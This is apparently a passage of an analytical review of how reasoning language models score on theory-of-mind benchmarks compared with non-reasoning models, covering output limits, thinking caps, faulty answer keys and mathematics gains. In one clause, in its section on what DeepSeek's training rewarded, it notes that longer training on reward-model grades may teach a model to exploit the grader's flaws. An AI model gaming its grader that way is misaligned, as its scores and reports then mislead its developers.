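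| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 100.0 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 |

On first-order questions, the reasoning model leads in all five pairings, though Qwen3-8B leads by only about a point. On second-order and higher questions, o3 and Qwen3-32B keep their lead, while R1, o4-mini and Qwen3-8B fall behind. R1 trails V3 by 41 points on fourth-order questions.

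That gap probably exaggerates how much better V3 is at nested beliefs. V3's scores hardly change between the first order and the fourth, although a model that works through each character's view in turn should score lower with four levels than with one. Some of V3's fourth-order score may come from a preference for early locations, which yields more correct answers on Hi-ToM as the order rises. Gong and colleagues do not test for this preference, but it would be easy to check by counting how often V3's wrong answers at low orders name an early location.

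R1's 19.6% is suspiciously low, since guessing among the three containers in the pepper story would score about 33%. A model that reasons badly should still pick a container from the story most of the time, so some of R1's failures may be missing answers. The team limited output to 2,048 tokens where possible, which may have cut R1 off mid-reasoning. R1 also came close to V3's score when the team removed the answer options. Both points are evidence against attributing the gap to a lack of theory of mind.

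The two modes of Qwen3-32B also succeed on different questions. Of the 240 fourth-order questions, both modes answered 58 correctly, only the thinking mode answered another 49, and only the non-thinking mode another 39. Gong and colleagues interpret this as complementary strengths, and suggest that a system could learn when to think at length and when to answer quickly. But if the two modes' successes were independent, they would share about 43 questions (107 × 97 / 240), not far below 58, so many correct answers at this order could also be partly luck. Running each mode twice with slightly reworded prompts would help test this. If the results differed between two runs of the same mode almost as often as between the two modes, there would be no special strengths to combine.

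### How the baseline changes the conclusion

De Haan and colleagues used scores from Kim and colleagues (2025) because they found that running the benchmarks on newer models themselves, as they had planned, would be too expensive and too harmful to the environment. They conclude that reasoning models do significantly better than most non-reasoning models on most of the benchmarks, though GPT-4o sometimes matches them. The scores for direct answers support this conclusion. With o1 and o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, the six reasoning models average 65% on ParaphrasedToMi, 21% on FANToM and 63% on MMToM-QA, compared with 57%, 3% and 49% for the four non-reasoning models. Both groups average about 97% on BigToM.

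De Haan and colleagues' table omits the results for non-reasoning models given a chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-4o scores 67.0% on ParaphrasedToMi with such a prompt, which considerably changes the comparison with reasoning models.

| Reasoning model | ParaphrasedToMi | Lead over GPT-4o answering directly | Lead over GPT-4o with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70.8% | +11.3 | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3% | +8.8 | +1.3 |
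| o1-preview | 68.0% | +8.5 | +1.0 |
| o3-mini | 64.5% | +5.0 | −2.5 |
| QwQ | 58.8% | −0.7 | −8.2 |

The scores are consistent with a test of 400 questions, which would give each percentage a standard error of a little over 2 points. In the last column, only QwQ's deficit is clearly larger than chance would produce. Kim and colleagues (2025) also report that o1 scored below chain-of-thought prompting on FANToM.

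MMToM-QA is an exception. GPT-4o's best result there, using thought-tracing and a chain of thought together, only about matched o3-mini's 69% and was below o1's 76%. The general claim by Kim and colleagues (2025) that reasoning training does not carry over to social reasoning is therefore too strong for this benchmark.

On Hi-ToM, the lead of Qwen3-32B's thinking mode over its non-thinking mode also depends on the baseline, even though both modes share the same pretraining. In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues found that the non-thinking mode scored 52.5% when answering directly and 64.7% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The thinking mode scored 68.0% in the main comparison, 15.5 points above the direct answers and 3.3 above the prompted reasoning. The non-thinking mode scored 58.6% in the main comparison, between its two scores in the separate experiment, so the prompt used there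 was evidently different again. V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% with the same kind of chain-of-thought prompt, close to o3's 74.7%.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. For everyday use, where nobody writes special prompts, the relevant comparison is with non-reasoning models that answer directly, and reasoning models often do better. Compared with non-reasoning models that also write out their reasoning, they gain a few points at most on these tests, except for o1 on MMToM-QA and perhaps o3 on Hi-ToM.

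De Haan and colleagues think reasoning training makes models more robust, meaning that a model more reliably finds a solution it could already reach, and they do not claim that it creates a new ability. They point to FANToM, where the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is widest and where one inconsistent answer fails a whole set of questions. But the reasoning models o3-mini and QwQ almost never got a whole set right. De Haan and colleagues also note that what they call distilled models do much worse on FANToM, and say they have no satisfactory explanation.

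A non-reasoning model provides better evidence for their view. Qwen 2.5 72B scored zero on FANToM when it answered directly and stayed near zero with thought-tracing alone. With thought-tracing followed by a chain of thought, it reached 32.1%, slightly above o1 at its medium setting. Qwen was therefore already able to answer whole sets consistently, as the robustness view predicts. The result also shows that a model can become more consistent without reinforcement learning, so the FANToM gap is not good evidence of what that training specifically does. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare reasoning models with other ways of getting a model to think for longer.

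### FANToM with newer models

The models in these comparisons are old by the standards of late 2026. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Frei reran FANToM on four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 had an all-correct score of 67.4%, and the others also scored above 60%. In the original 2023 study, GPT-4 had the best model score, 12.3%, and people scored 87.5%.

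The rise looks less abrupt when measured per question. Each set has 12 questions, so if errors were independent, accuracy on each question would have risen from 84% to 97%. The true accuracies are probably lower because errors tend to cluster.

To save money, Frei used only 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets in the rerun, chosen to keep the same mix of question types and conversation lengths. With that many sets, GPT-5.5's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the order of the four models may not be reliable. To improve the grading, Frei replaced the original rules with a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, which may well accept correct answers that the rules rejected for their wording. GPT-4's 12.3% comes from the old rules, so an unknown part of the increase may be due to the new grader, though probably not most of it, given how large the increase is.

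The models do seem to perform worse than people, but the human score is based on only 32 sets, and a model given the students' shorter list of questions would presumably score somewhat higher.

The rerun cannot show how much reasoning training contributed, because Frei did not include a non-reasoning model or run any of the four with reasoning switched off. In earlier tests by Kim and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o scored 11.1%, no better than GPT-4 in 2023, while o1 and R1 scored 30.2% and 37.9%. The first large improvement therefore came with reasoning models, but it also came with newer base models, and by then FANToM had been public for over a year, long enough for its conversations to enter the training data.

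The newer models still did better when choosing between two statements of a character's belief than when listing everyone who knew something. Humans scored about the same on every type of question. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins. Claude Opus 4.8 listed Nathaniel among those who knew about it, because Josue had told "the group". GPT-5.5 tended to make the opposite mistake, leaving characters off its lists unless the text confirmed that they had taken in the information.

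Some of the remaining errors may be due to faults in the benchmark. In another conversation, Collin describes a New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The answer marked correct is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she was not there when he described it. The model's answer was that Collin believes she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. Frei considers this answer defensible and, after a reader of the post raised the same problem, suggested that graders look at a model's reasoning as well as its answer. If many items are like this one, a perfect score would partly measure agreement with the answer key, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and people would be harder to interpret.

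## Experiments that change how long the same model thinks

Two models usually differ in their weights as well as in how much they think, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of thinking. Varying how long a single model thinks avoids this problem. Gong and colleagues did this in several ways and concluded that long thinking hurts performance on difficult theory-of-mind questions. The effects they found are large, but a limit on output length may have caused many of them.

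### Less thinking, higher scores on Hi-ToM

OpenAI's o3 has a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at low effort and 69.3% at high effort. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the setting made almost no difference.

With the open Qwen3 models, Gong and colleagues could cap the thinking directly. When a chain of thought reached a set number of tokens, their program inserted the marker that normally ends the thinking, which forced the model to answer. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, compared with 48.1% without a cap and 55.8% with thinking off, so thinking helped this model when it was capped. (Elsewhere the paper gives the best cap for this model as 1,000 tokens.) Qwen3-32B did best with a cap of 2,000 tokens on Hi-ToM and 1,000 on ToMATO, where the cap raised its score only from 71.4% to 72.8%.

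The low-effort score for o3 understates how well it did, because some of Hi-ToM's answer keys contradict each other. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 600 different questions, each released twice with different prompts. For 138 of them, the two copies have different answers marked as correct. Gong and colleagues' scores are consistent with a test on all 1,200 items. On that test, a model that gives the same answer to both copies of a question can score at most 88.5%, so o3 at low effort was within 5 points of the maximum. The faulty keys are unlikely to explain the fall at high effort, because they were the same at every setting.

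### The output limit

Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English text at the usual four or five characters per token. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster at that length, so many of them may be chains of thought that were cut off before R1 gave an answer. This explanation is an inference from these numbers, and the team did not report it. The team also did not report how many answers were unfinished or how it scored them, but a test of accuracy would normally count them as wrong.

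If this explanation is right, capping the thinking would raise scores even if long thinking did no harm, because a model that has to stop thinking after 1,500 tokens still has 548 left for its answer. If Qwen3-8B would get half of its unfinished questions right when made to answer them, its gain of 22.5 points would require it to have run out of tokens on 45% of the questions. That share is high but not implausible for a small model working through stories with five characters and 15 answer options.

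A token limit can also lower the same model's mathematics scores when thinking is on. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a limit of 256 tokens, it scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. With thinking on, 98.6% of its responses hit the limit, and the few that finished before it were all correct. The score with thinking on caught up only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens, the limit that Gong's team used.

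*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) tested a remedy similar to the caps. When Qwen3-14B had only 512 tokens for both thinking and answering, it often did not reach an answer. Ending its thinking after 512 tokens and allowing another 1,500 for the answer raised the share of readable answers by 53 to 78 percentage points, depending on the test. Because the remedy both forced the model to stop thinking and gave it more tokens, the result does not show how much each change contributed.

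The token limit may not fully explain these results. Qwen3-8B did best when its thinking was capped below 2,000 tokens, although a 2,000-token cap would still have left 48 tokens for its answer, which is enough to name an option. Longer thinking may have lowered this model's score slightly, unless the model tended to explain its answers and needed more than 48 tokens.

The fall in o3's score is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not say whether the output limit applied to o3. If it did, o3 would have reached the limit more often at high effort, since OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output. Otherwise, the fall is the best evidence that extra thinking lowers scores. Rerunning the test with a much higher limit and counting the missing answers would show which explanation is right.

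### Long answers and wrong answers

Gong and colleagues also note that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, especially at higher orders of belief. Even without an output limit, this would not show that length causes errors, because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right, and writes 1,500 on each hard one and gets 40% right. Its long answers are wrong six times as often as its short ones, but this could happen even if every extra token made the model more likely to be right.

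The link between length and error also depends on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on ParaphrasedToMi, every reasoning model used more tokens when it got a belief question wrong than when it got one right. On MMToM-QA, right answers were about as long as wrong ones, or longer. They also counted the separate lines of thought in R1's answers. On ParaphrasedToMi, its wrong answers averaged 9.69 and its right answers 6.21. On MMToM-QA, the averages were 6.83 and 6.45.

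*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", uses a better design. It samples eight answers to each question, with no limit on thinking, and sorts them by length. Long and short answers to the same question can then be compared, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the result. The same could be done for belief questions. Some doubt would remain about whether longer thinking affects accuracy, because a model that goes wrong early may think for longer as a result.

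### Reasoning effort on other benchmarks

Kim and colleagues (2025) varied the effort setting of two older OpenAI models. The FANToM scores below are the percentage of conversations in which a model correctly answered every question about who knew a given fact.

| Model and benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, ParaphrasedToMi | 67.8 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, ParaphrasedToMi | 64.0 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
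| o1, MMToM-QA | 76.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, MMToM-QA | 55.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 |
| o1, FANToM | 51.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| o3-mini, FANToM | 11.8 | 19.6 | 33.3 |

No score in the table is lower at high effort than at low effort, and several are clearly higher. On BigToM, both models were close to the maximum at every setting. Kim and colleagues (2025) emphasize that higher effort does not reliably improve scores, which is a fair description of the results for o1 on MMToM-QA and o3-mini on ParaphrasedToMi. But their results do not support the idea that more thinking generally makes a model worse at theory of mind.

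o3-mini's average score on ParaphrasedToMi stayed flat, but its false-belief score rose from 62.5% at low effort to 99.5% at high effort, while its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. At both effort levels, it named the original container 28 points more often when the character missed the move than when the character saw it. By this measure, the extra thinking made o3-mini more inclined to treat characters as mistaken, but did not make its answers depend more on what the characters saw.

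The extra effort did help o1. Its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% while its false-belief score stayed close to 100%, and the same difference grew from 35.5 to 46 points.

Extra thinking also makes little difference on some tasks other than theory of mind. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on factual questions and found that o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

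### Removing the answer options

Gong and colleagues suspected that the 15 answer options in Hi-ToM distract reasoning models. In the chains of thought they read, models often went through the options looking for a reason to pick one instead of working out the answer from the story. When the team removed the options and had the models name the container themselves, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with thinking off.

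Removing the options should make a question harder, if anything, so these gains are surprising. The team's explanation is plausible, but the output limit could also explain them. Considering 15 containers one by one takes many tokens, and most of the containers may not appear in the story. Without the options, a chain of thought may be short enough to finish within the limit. That would also explain why the model gained nothing with thinking off, when its answers are short anyway. The paper does not report the average length of R1's answers with and without options, which would help separate the two explanations.

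### Two interventions

Gong and colleagues then designed two methods for stopping unproductive thinking. The first, Slow-to-Fast, uses a program to count how many times the model writes "wait", a word reasoning models often write before rechecking a conclusion. The program replaces the third "wait" with a ready-made instruction to choose an answer by intuition. The table shows scores with and without Slow-to-Fast.

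| Model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 → 55.7 | 64.8 → 70.0 | 72.9 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 → 68.2 | 71.4 → 72.4 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 → 39.7 | 49.0 → 50.5 | 55.9 → 56.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 → 70.1 | 70.6 → 70.8 | 77.3 → 76.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6 → 45.1 | 58.6 → 57.8 | 65.5 → 62.6 |

The largest gain is 13 points, for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on Hi-ToM. Qwen3-8B also improved on Hi-ToM, but only to the level it reaches with thinking off, far below the 70.6% it scored with a simple cap. Counting "wait" therefore seems a poor way to decide when this model should stop. The experiment also lacks a control that stops the models at a similar average length regardless of what they write. Without one, we can't tell whether a third "wait" indicates bad reasoning or just that the model is about to reach its length limit.

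The second method, Think-to-Match, also hides the answer options, so the model starts by thinking about the story and question alone. When it is about to finish thinking, or to write its third "wait", the program reveals the options and the model picks the closest one. This improved scores on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many questions have no single obvious answer. In a ToMBench story, the manager Li Yun has been reading Zhang Wei's performance review and nods as Zhang Wei walks past. The model interpreted the nod as a gesture of support and made up some options of its own. None of the real options mentions support, and the one marked correct is that Li Yun wants to tell Zhang Wei about a high evaluation. The model still picked the correct option, but settling on an interpretation before seeing the options could lead it to a wrong one.

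### Step-by-step prompts

Prompting a model to reason step by step is a milder way to make it think for longer. On Hi-ToM, such prompts raised scores by about 6 points for DeepSeek-V3 and about 12 for Qwen3-32B with thinking off. Gong and colleagues interpret these gains as evidence that moderate reasoning is best.

Faulty answer keys may explain part of these gains. Hi-ToM includes two copies of each question, only one of which asks for step-by-step reasoning. The average of the scores with and without this prompt is 69.4% for V3 and 58.6% for Qwen3-32B, exactly what the models scored in the team's main comparison. The team therefore probably used the two copies as released. If so, the keys gave different answers under the two prompts for 138 of the 600 questions. The gains amount to about 35 questions for V3 and 73 for Qwen3-32B, so the keys could in principle account for either gain. The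 main comparison's Hi-ToM scores for non-reasoning models would also already include step-by-step answers to half of the items.

Step-by-step prompts can also lower scores. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step-by-step" to the end of first-order ToMATO questions, which have four options. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 60.5% to 73.7%, but GPT-4o mini fell from 77.7% to 50.5% and Llama 3 8B fell from 54.9% to 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

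Llama scored much higher, at 64.0%, when the same sentence was the start of its own reply, a technique called prefilling. The prompt also required a strict answer format, and Llama probably scored lower with the instruction at the end of the question because it often failed to give a readable answer. Moving one sentence is unlikely to change a model's grasp of other minds that much.

Prefilling the reply with "Let's put ourselves in Liam's shoes", using the relevant character's name, worked better still. Llama scored 67.5% on ToMATO and 59.2% on ToMBench, where the step-by-step sentence had given 54.6%. Its reasoning was slightly longer than with the step-by-step sentence on ToMATO (173 tokens against 168) and slightly shorter on ToMBench (125 against 135), so the improvement came from the content of the reasoning rather than its length.

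Models can also use extra computation to make more than one attempt. In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had models write several step-by-step accounts of what each character believes. A separate model, trained to check such steps, scored the accounts and picked the best. This improved results for models of various sizes on several benchmarks.

### Thinking on and off in newer models

In two smaller tests of newer models, more thinking made little overall difference. In *OmniToM* (2026), models list the beliefs in a story and then label them. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 92.97% correctly with thinking off and 92.92% with thinking on, and GPT-5 scored 92.00% at low effort and 92.46% at medium. These figures come from only 21 stories.

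On the common-sense trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's overall score by 3 points. It added 33.3 points on questions about social intent and subtracted 20 on questions about the scope of words. Both changes are multiples of one fifteenth, so each category may have had as few as 15 answers, and neither figure is very reliable.

A model at high effort can score well on Hi-ToM. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 400 of its questions to Gemini 3 Flash with a step-by-step prompt. At its default setting of high effort, the model scored 92.25% overall and 83.75% at the fourth order. They varied the effort only with their own method, which builds each character's view of events in turn. With that method, Gemini scored 97.25% at low effort and 98.5% at high, while GPT-5.4 scored 100% at every setting. Each step of the method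 is easy for the model, so these results give little evidence of how effort affects a model that has to organize its own thinking.

The clearest evidence in favour of thinking comes from HopToM, a benchmark that You and colleagues built because they considered Hi-ToM's higher orders too easy. They count how many different events a reader needs to settle every belief in the chain. In the pepper story, "Where does Lily think Alexander thinks the pepper is?" needs only one event, because both were there when Lily put the pepper in the pantry. "Where does Alexander think Lily thinks the pepper is?" needs two, since Alexander's own belief depends on a later move. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four events, whereas every fourth-order question in HopToM's main set needs four and every fifth-order question needs five. People who could not reread the stories got only about 9% of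 these HopToM questions right.

You and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives the average scores of the four models.

| | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Thinking on | 60.5% | 57.9% |

The comparison is inexact because the direct answers cover both dialogues and narrated stories, while the step-by-step answers cover only the stories. But that difference is unlikely to explain a threefold increase. Gong and colleagues argue that long thinking hurts most on the most complex questions. The questions here are more complex than Hi-ToM's, yet thinking greatly improves the scores.

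## Gains on theory of mind compared with gains in mathematics

Reasoning models make far fewer mistakes in mathematics than their non-reasoning counterparts. On most theory-of-mind tests, the same pairs of models differ much less, and on some the reasoning model does worse. Comparing the two gains within a pair is useful even if the models differ in more than their reasoning training. If o1 had better pretraining than GPT-4o, for example, that probably helped it in both subjects, so pretraining could explain either gain more easily than the difference between the gains.

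### Points gained and errors removed

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores for both pairs on two mathematics tests. AIME 2024 is a competition for strong American high school students, and MATH-500 has 500 problems ranging from easy to hard. The last column of the table gives the share of errors removed, which is the gain divided by the largest gain possible:

share of errors removed = (new score − old score) / (100% − old score)

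A negative share means that the reasoning model made more errors. On the theory-of-mind tests, GPT-4o answered directly and o1 used its medium setting.

| Models and test | Scores | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1, AIME 2024 | 9.3 → 79.2 | +69.9 | 77% |
| GPT-4o → o1, MATH-500 | 74.6 → 96.4 | +21.8 | 86% |
| GPT-4o → o1, MMToM-QA | 56.5 → 76.0 | +19.5 | 45% |
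| GPT-4o → o1, FANToM | 11.1 → 30.2 | +19.1 | 21% |
| GPT-4o → o1, ParaphrasedToMi | 59.5 → 70.8 | +11.3 | 28% |
| GPT-4o → o1, BigToM | 98.0 → 98.8 | +0.8 | 40% |
| V3 → R1, AIME 2024 | 39.2 → 79.8 | +40.6 | 67% |
| V3 → R1, MATH-500 | 90.2 → 97.3 | +7.1 | 72% |
| V3 → R1, ToMBench | 76.3 → 80.1 | +3.8 | 16% |
| V3 → R1, ToMATO | 78.2 → 74.9 | −3.3 | −15% |
| V3 → R1, Hi-ToM | 69.4 → 54.9 | −14.5 | −47% |

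Gains in percentage points are misleading when the earlier score is already high. R1 gained 7.1 points over V3 on MATH-500, less than o1 gained over GPT-4o on ParaphrasedToMi. But the error rate on MATH-500 fell from 9.8% to 2.7%, a reduction of nearly three quarters, while the error rate on ParaphrasedToMi fell from 40.5% to 29.2%, a reduction of just over a quarter. The percentage of errors eliminated is also unreliable when few errors are left. The 40% reduction on BigToM represents a drop from five wrong answers to three.

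The share of errors removed is usually a better measure than the gain in points. During DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, accuracy on MATH problems rose from about 78% to 95% at the second-highest level of difficulty and from about 55% to 90% at the highest. The second gain is about twice as large in points, but the shares of errors removed are almost equal, at 77% and 78%. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the share, because it divides the gain and the initial error rate by the same number.

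The comparison of V3 with R1 probably understates what reasoning training adds in mathematics. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on mathematics, coding and logic answers that drew on an early version of R1, then gave it some reinforcement learning of its own. R1-Zero provides a clearer measure of the gain, because reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, cutting its errors by 74%.

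Faulty test items could make the theory-of-mind gains look too small, since better reasoning can't fix a wrong answer key, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. o1 would have removed 77% of the avoidable errors on ParaphrasedToMi, as it did on AIME, only if the best attainable score were about 74%. But Llama 3.3 70B reached 77.0% on this test with thought-tracing and a chain of thought, and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 76.0%. On FANToM, treating the human score of 87.5% as the maximum raises the share of avoidable errors that o1 removed only from 21% to 25%. On Hi-ToM, R1's score fell, which would be a loss whatever the maximum score.

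Mathematics tests can also become too easy to distinguish the best models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that this happened with MATH, so the company used AIME. It reports AIME scores of 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for an earlier version of o1, which is a 70% reduction in errors, close to the 77% in the table.

### How much the models could write

GPT-4o and V3 could already write out their working in mathematics, as chat models normally do on such problems. The table's theory-of-mind scores for GPT-4o are for direct answers, so a chain-of-thought baseline matches the mathematics comparison more closely. Against that baseline, o1 makes 12% fewer errors on ParaphrasedToMi, instead of 28% fewer. On FANToM, o1 scored 30.2%, below GPT-4o's 40.7% with chain-of-thought prompting, although there were so few question sets that the gap could be due to chance.

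Kim and colleagues (2025) report inconsistent scores for GPT-4o on MMToM-QA. With a chain of thought, it scored 56.0% overall, but 82.3% on the belief questions and 56.1% on the goal questions, which average about 69%. o1 made about 45% fewer errors than GPT-4o if the overall score is correct, but about 22% fewer if the separate scores are.

Some reported theory-of-mind gains are small partly because the baseline model could already reason before answering. But this doesn't explain why the gains in mathematics are larger, because the difference grows when the baselines are matched more closely.

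The output limit explains some of the difference for R1. DeepSeek allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens per answer in mathematics, 16 times the 2,048 that Gong and colleagues set where they could. R1 would very probably score far below 79.8% on AIME if it were limited to 2,048 tokens. Its losses on Hi-ToM and ToMATO are therefore weak evidence that its way of reasoning is poorly suited to social questions. The results for o1 are more reliable because its scores did not fall when it thought for longer. They probably would have fallen if a limit had been cutting off its answers.

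### What the training rewarded

Kim and colleagues (2025) and Gong and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to the difficulty of checking answers to social questions. This difficulty could matter during training, if developers reward only what they can check, or later, when the model reasons about a question.

The first possibility fits what DeepSeek has published about R1. Its reinforcement learning used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions. None of these categories covers social situations. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. Another 66,000 general prompts included role-playing and creative writing, which may involve some understanding of other people. But a reward model graded the answers for helpfulness, and DeepSeek used these prompts only in the last 400 steps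 of training, because longer training on such rewards may teach a model to exploit the grader's flaws.

R1's scores also improved most on what DeepSeek was rewarding at the time. During a stage focused on reasoning, its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its score on ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to users' requests, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. In the final stage, which added the general rewards, ArenaHard rose from 75.6% to 92.3% and AIME rose by less than 2 points. ArenaHard does not measure theory of mind, but the pattern suggests that training a model mostly on mathematics and code will not necessarily improve its other abilities as much.

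This explains why models received little training in theory of mind, but not why such training would be hard, since a program can check answers on tests such as ToMi and Hi-ToM.

Gong and colleagues favour the second possibility. They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, whereas long reasoning about minds adds noise and can replace a correct first impression. Their results do not fit this explanation very well. A model can check every step of a Hi-ToM answer by looking up who was in the room, yet R1's score dropped most on that benchmark. Its score rose on ToMBench, where many questions are vaguer.

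The paper also examines chains of thought that led to wrong answers. In one type of error, a model concludes that a character, Owen, believes an object is in its latest location, although he left before it was last moved. The model could have caught this by rereading the story. Other errors involve judgment, such as treating an ordinary exchange as a negotiation and so misreading the speakers' attitudes. The paper does not report how common each type was, which would help show how much of the problem is due to answers that are hard to check.

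### Whether formal reasoning carries over

From o1-preview to the full o1, performance improved much more in mathematics than in theory of mind, which gives some support to the conclusion of Kim and colleagues (2025) that training in mathematics and programming does not carry over to social reasoning. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens its most powerful model o1 up to third party developers*, the AIME score rose from 42% to 79.2%. Between the same two versions, scores rose from 68.0% to 70.8% on ParaphrasedToMi and from 70.4% to 76.0% on MMToM-QA, but fell from 44.4% to 30.2% on FANToM.

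The best evidence against their conclusion is their own results on the belief questions in MMToM-QA. On these questions, o1 made 77% fewer errors than GPT-4o did when answering directly, the same reduction as on AIME, and two thirds fewer than GPT-4o did with a chain of thought. On questions about the person's goal, the reductions were only 34% and 9%.

R1 shows a similar pattern on ToMBench. It made 48% fewer errors than V3 on questions about beliefs, but only about 10% fewer on emotions and 9% fewer on intentions, and it did slightly worse than V3 on desires.

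Formal reasoning probably carries over much better to working out what someone believes than to working out what they want or feel. Inferring a belief from what a person has seen is a lot like solving a logic puzzle, while inferring wants and feelings depends more on knowing how people behave. o1 gained little on ParaphrasedToMi even though its questions are also about beliefs, but most of the points it lost were on true-belief questions, where the stories are often unclear about who saw what.

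### New abilities or more reliable answers

Reasoning training might also help mainly by making a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts.

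Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more useful in practice, even though it can now solve only one of the two problems.

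Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, reasoning-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Because lucky guesses count as successes, the researchers also read some of the solutions, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved.

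The training algorithm helps explain the result. DeepSeek's version has the model write 16 answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get all 16 wrong 98% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same weakness and argues that training with a curriculum can enable a model to solve problems that its base version could not.

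Other replies dispute that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) review the debate in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* and cite a study in which trained models found solutions absent from the base model. They suggest that the outcome depends on earlier training. In experiments with artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped models solve new kinds of problems if fine-tuning had first taught them the basic skills separately, but not if it had taught them complete solutions. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their result, and the models they tested were small by the standards of 2026.

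If Yue and colleagues are right, greater reliability alone removed most of the errors in mathematics, so their finding does not by itself explain the smaller gains in theory of mind. The rest of the explanation may be that prompting corrects more errors in theory of mind than in mathematics. A chain-of-thought prompt removed a third of GPT-4o's errors on FANToM, more than the switch to o1 did, and a two-step prompt removed nearly all the errors of two base models that Steele and colleagues tested. On AIME, GPT-4o and V3 can write out their working and still get most problems wrong.

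The most likely explanation for the small gains is therefore that many theory-of-mind questions need only a few reasoning steps. Once a prompt gets a model to take those steps, reasoning training adds little, especially if the training included few social questions.

Pass@k could test whether reasoning training gives models new abilities in theory of mind, but it would not work with ordinary multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses between two options has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. FANToM's question sets would be more suitable, because a model that guesses 12 yes-no answers has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting them all right in one attempt.

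### Theory of mind and mathematics in late 2026

If the gains are small because the questions are short, thinking should help more on tests that need many steps. The HopToM results of You and colleagues fit this prediction. For the four recent models they tested, turning thinking on removed about 35% of the errors left by a step-by-step prompt, at both the fourth and fifth orders. The corresponding figure for o1 and GPT-4o on ParaphrasedToMi was 12%.

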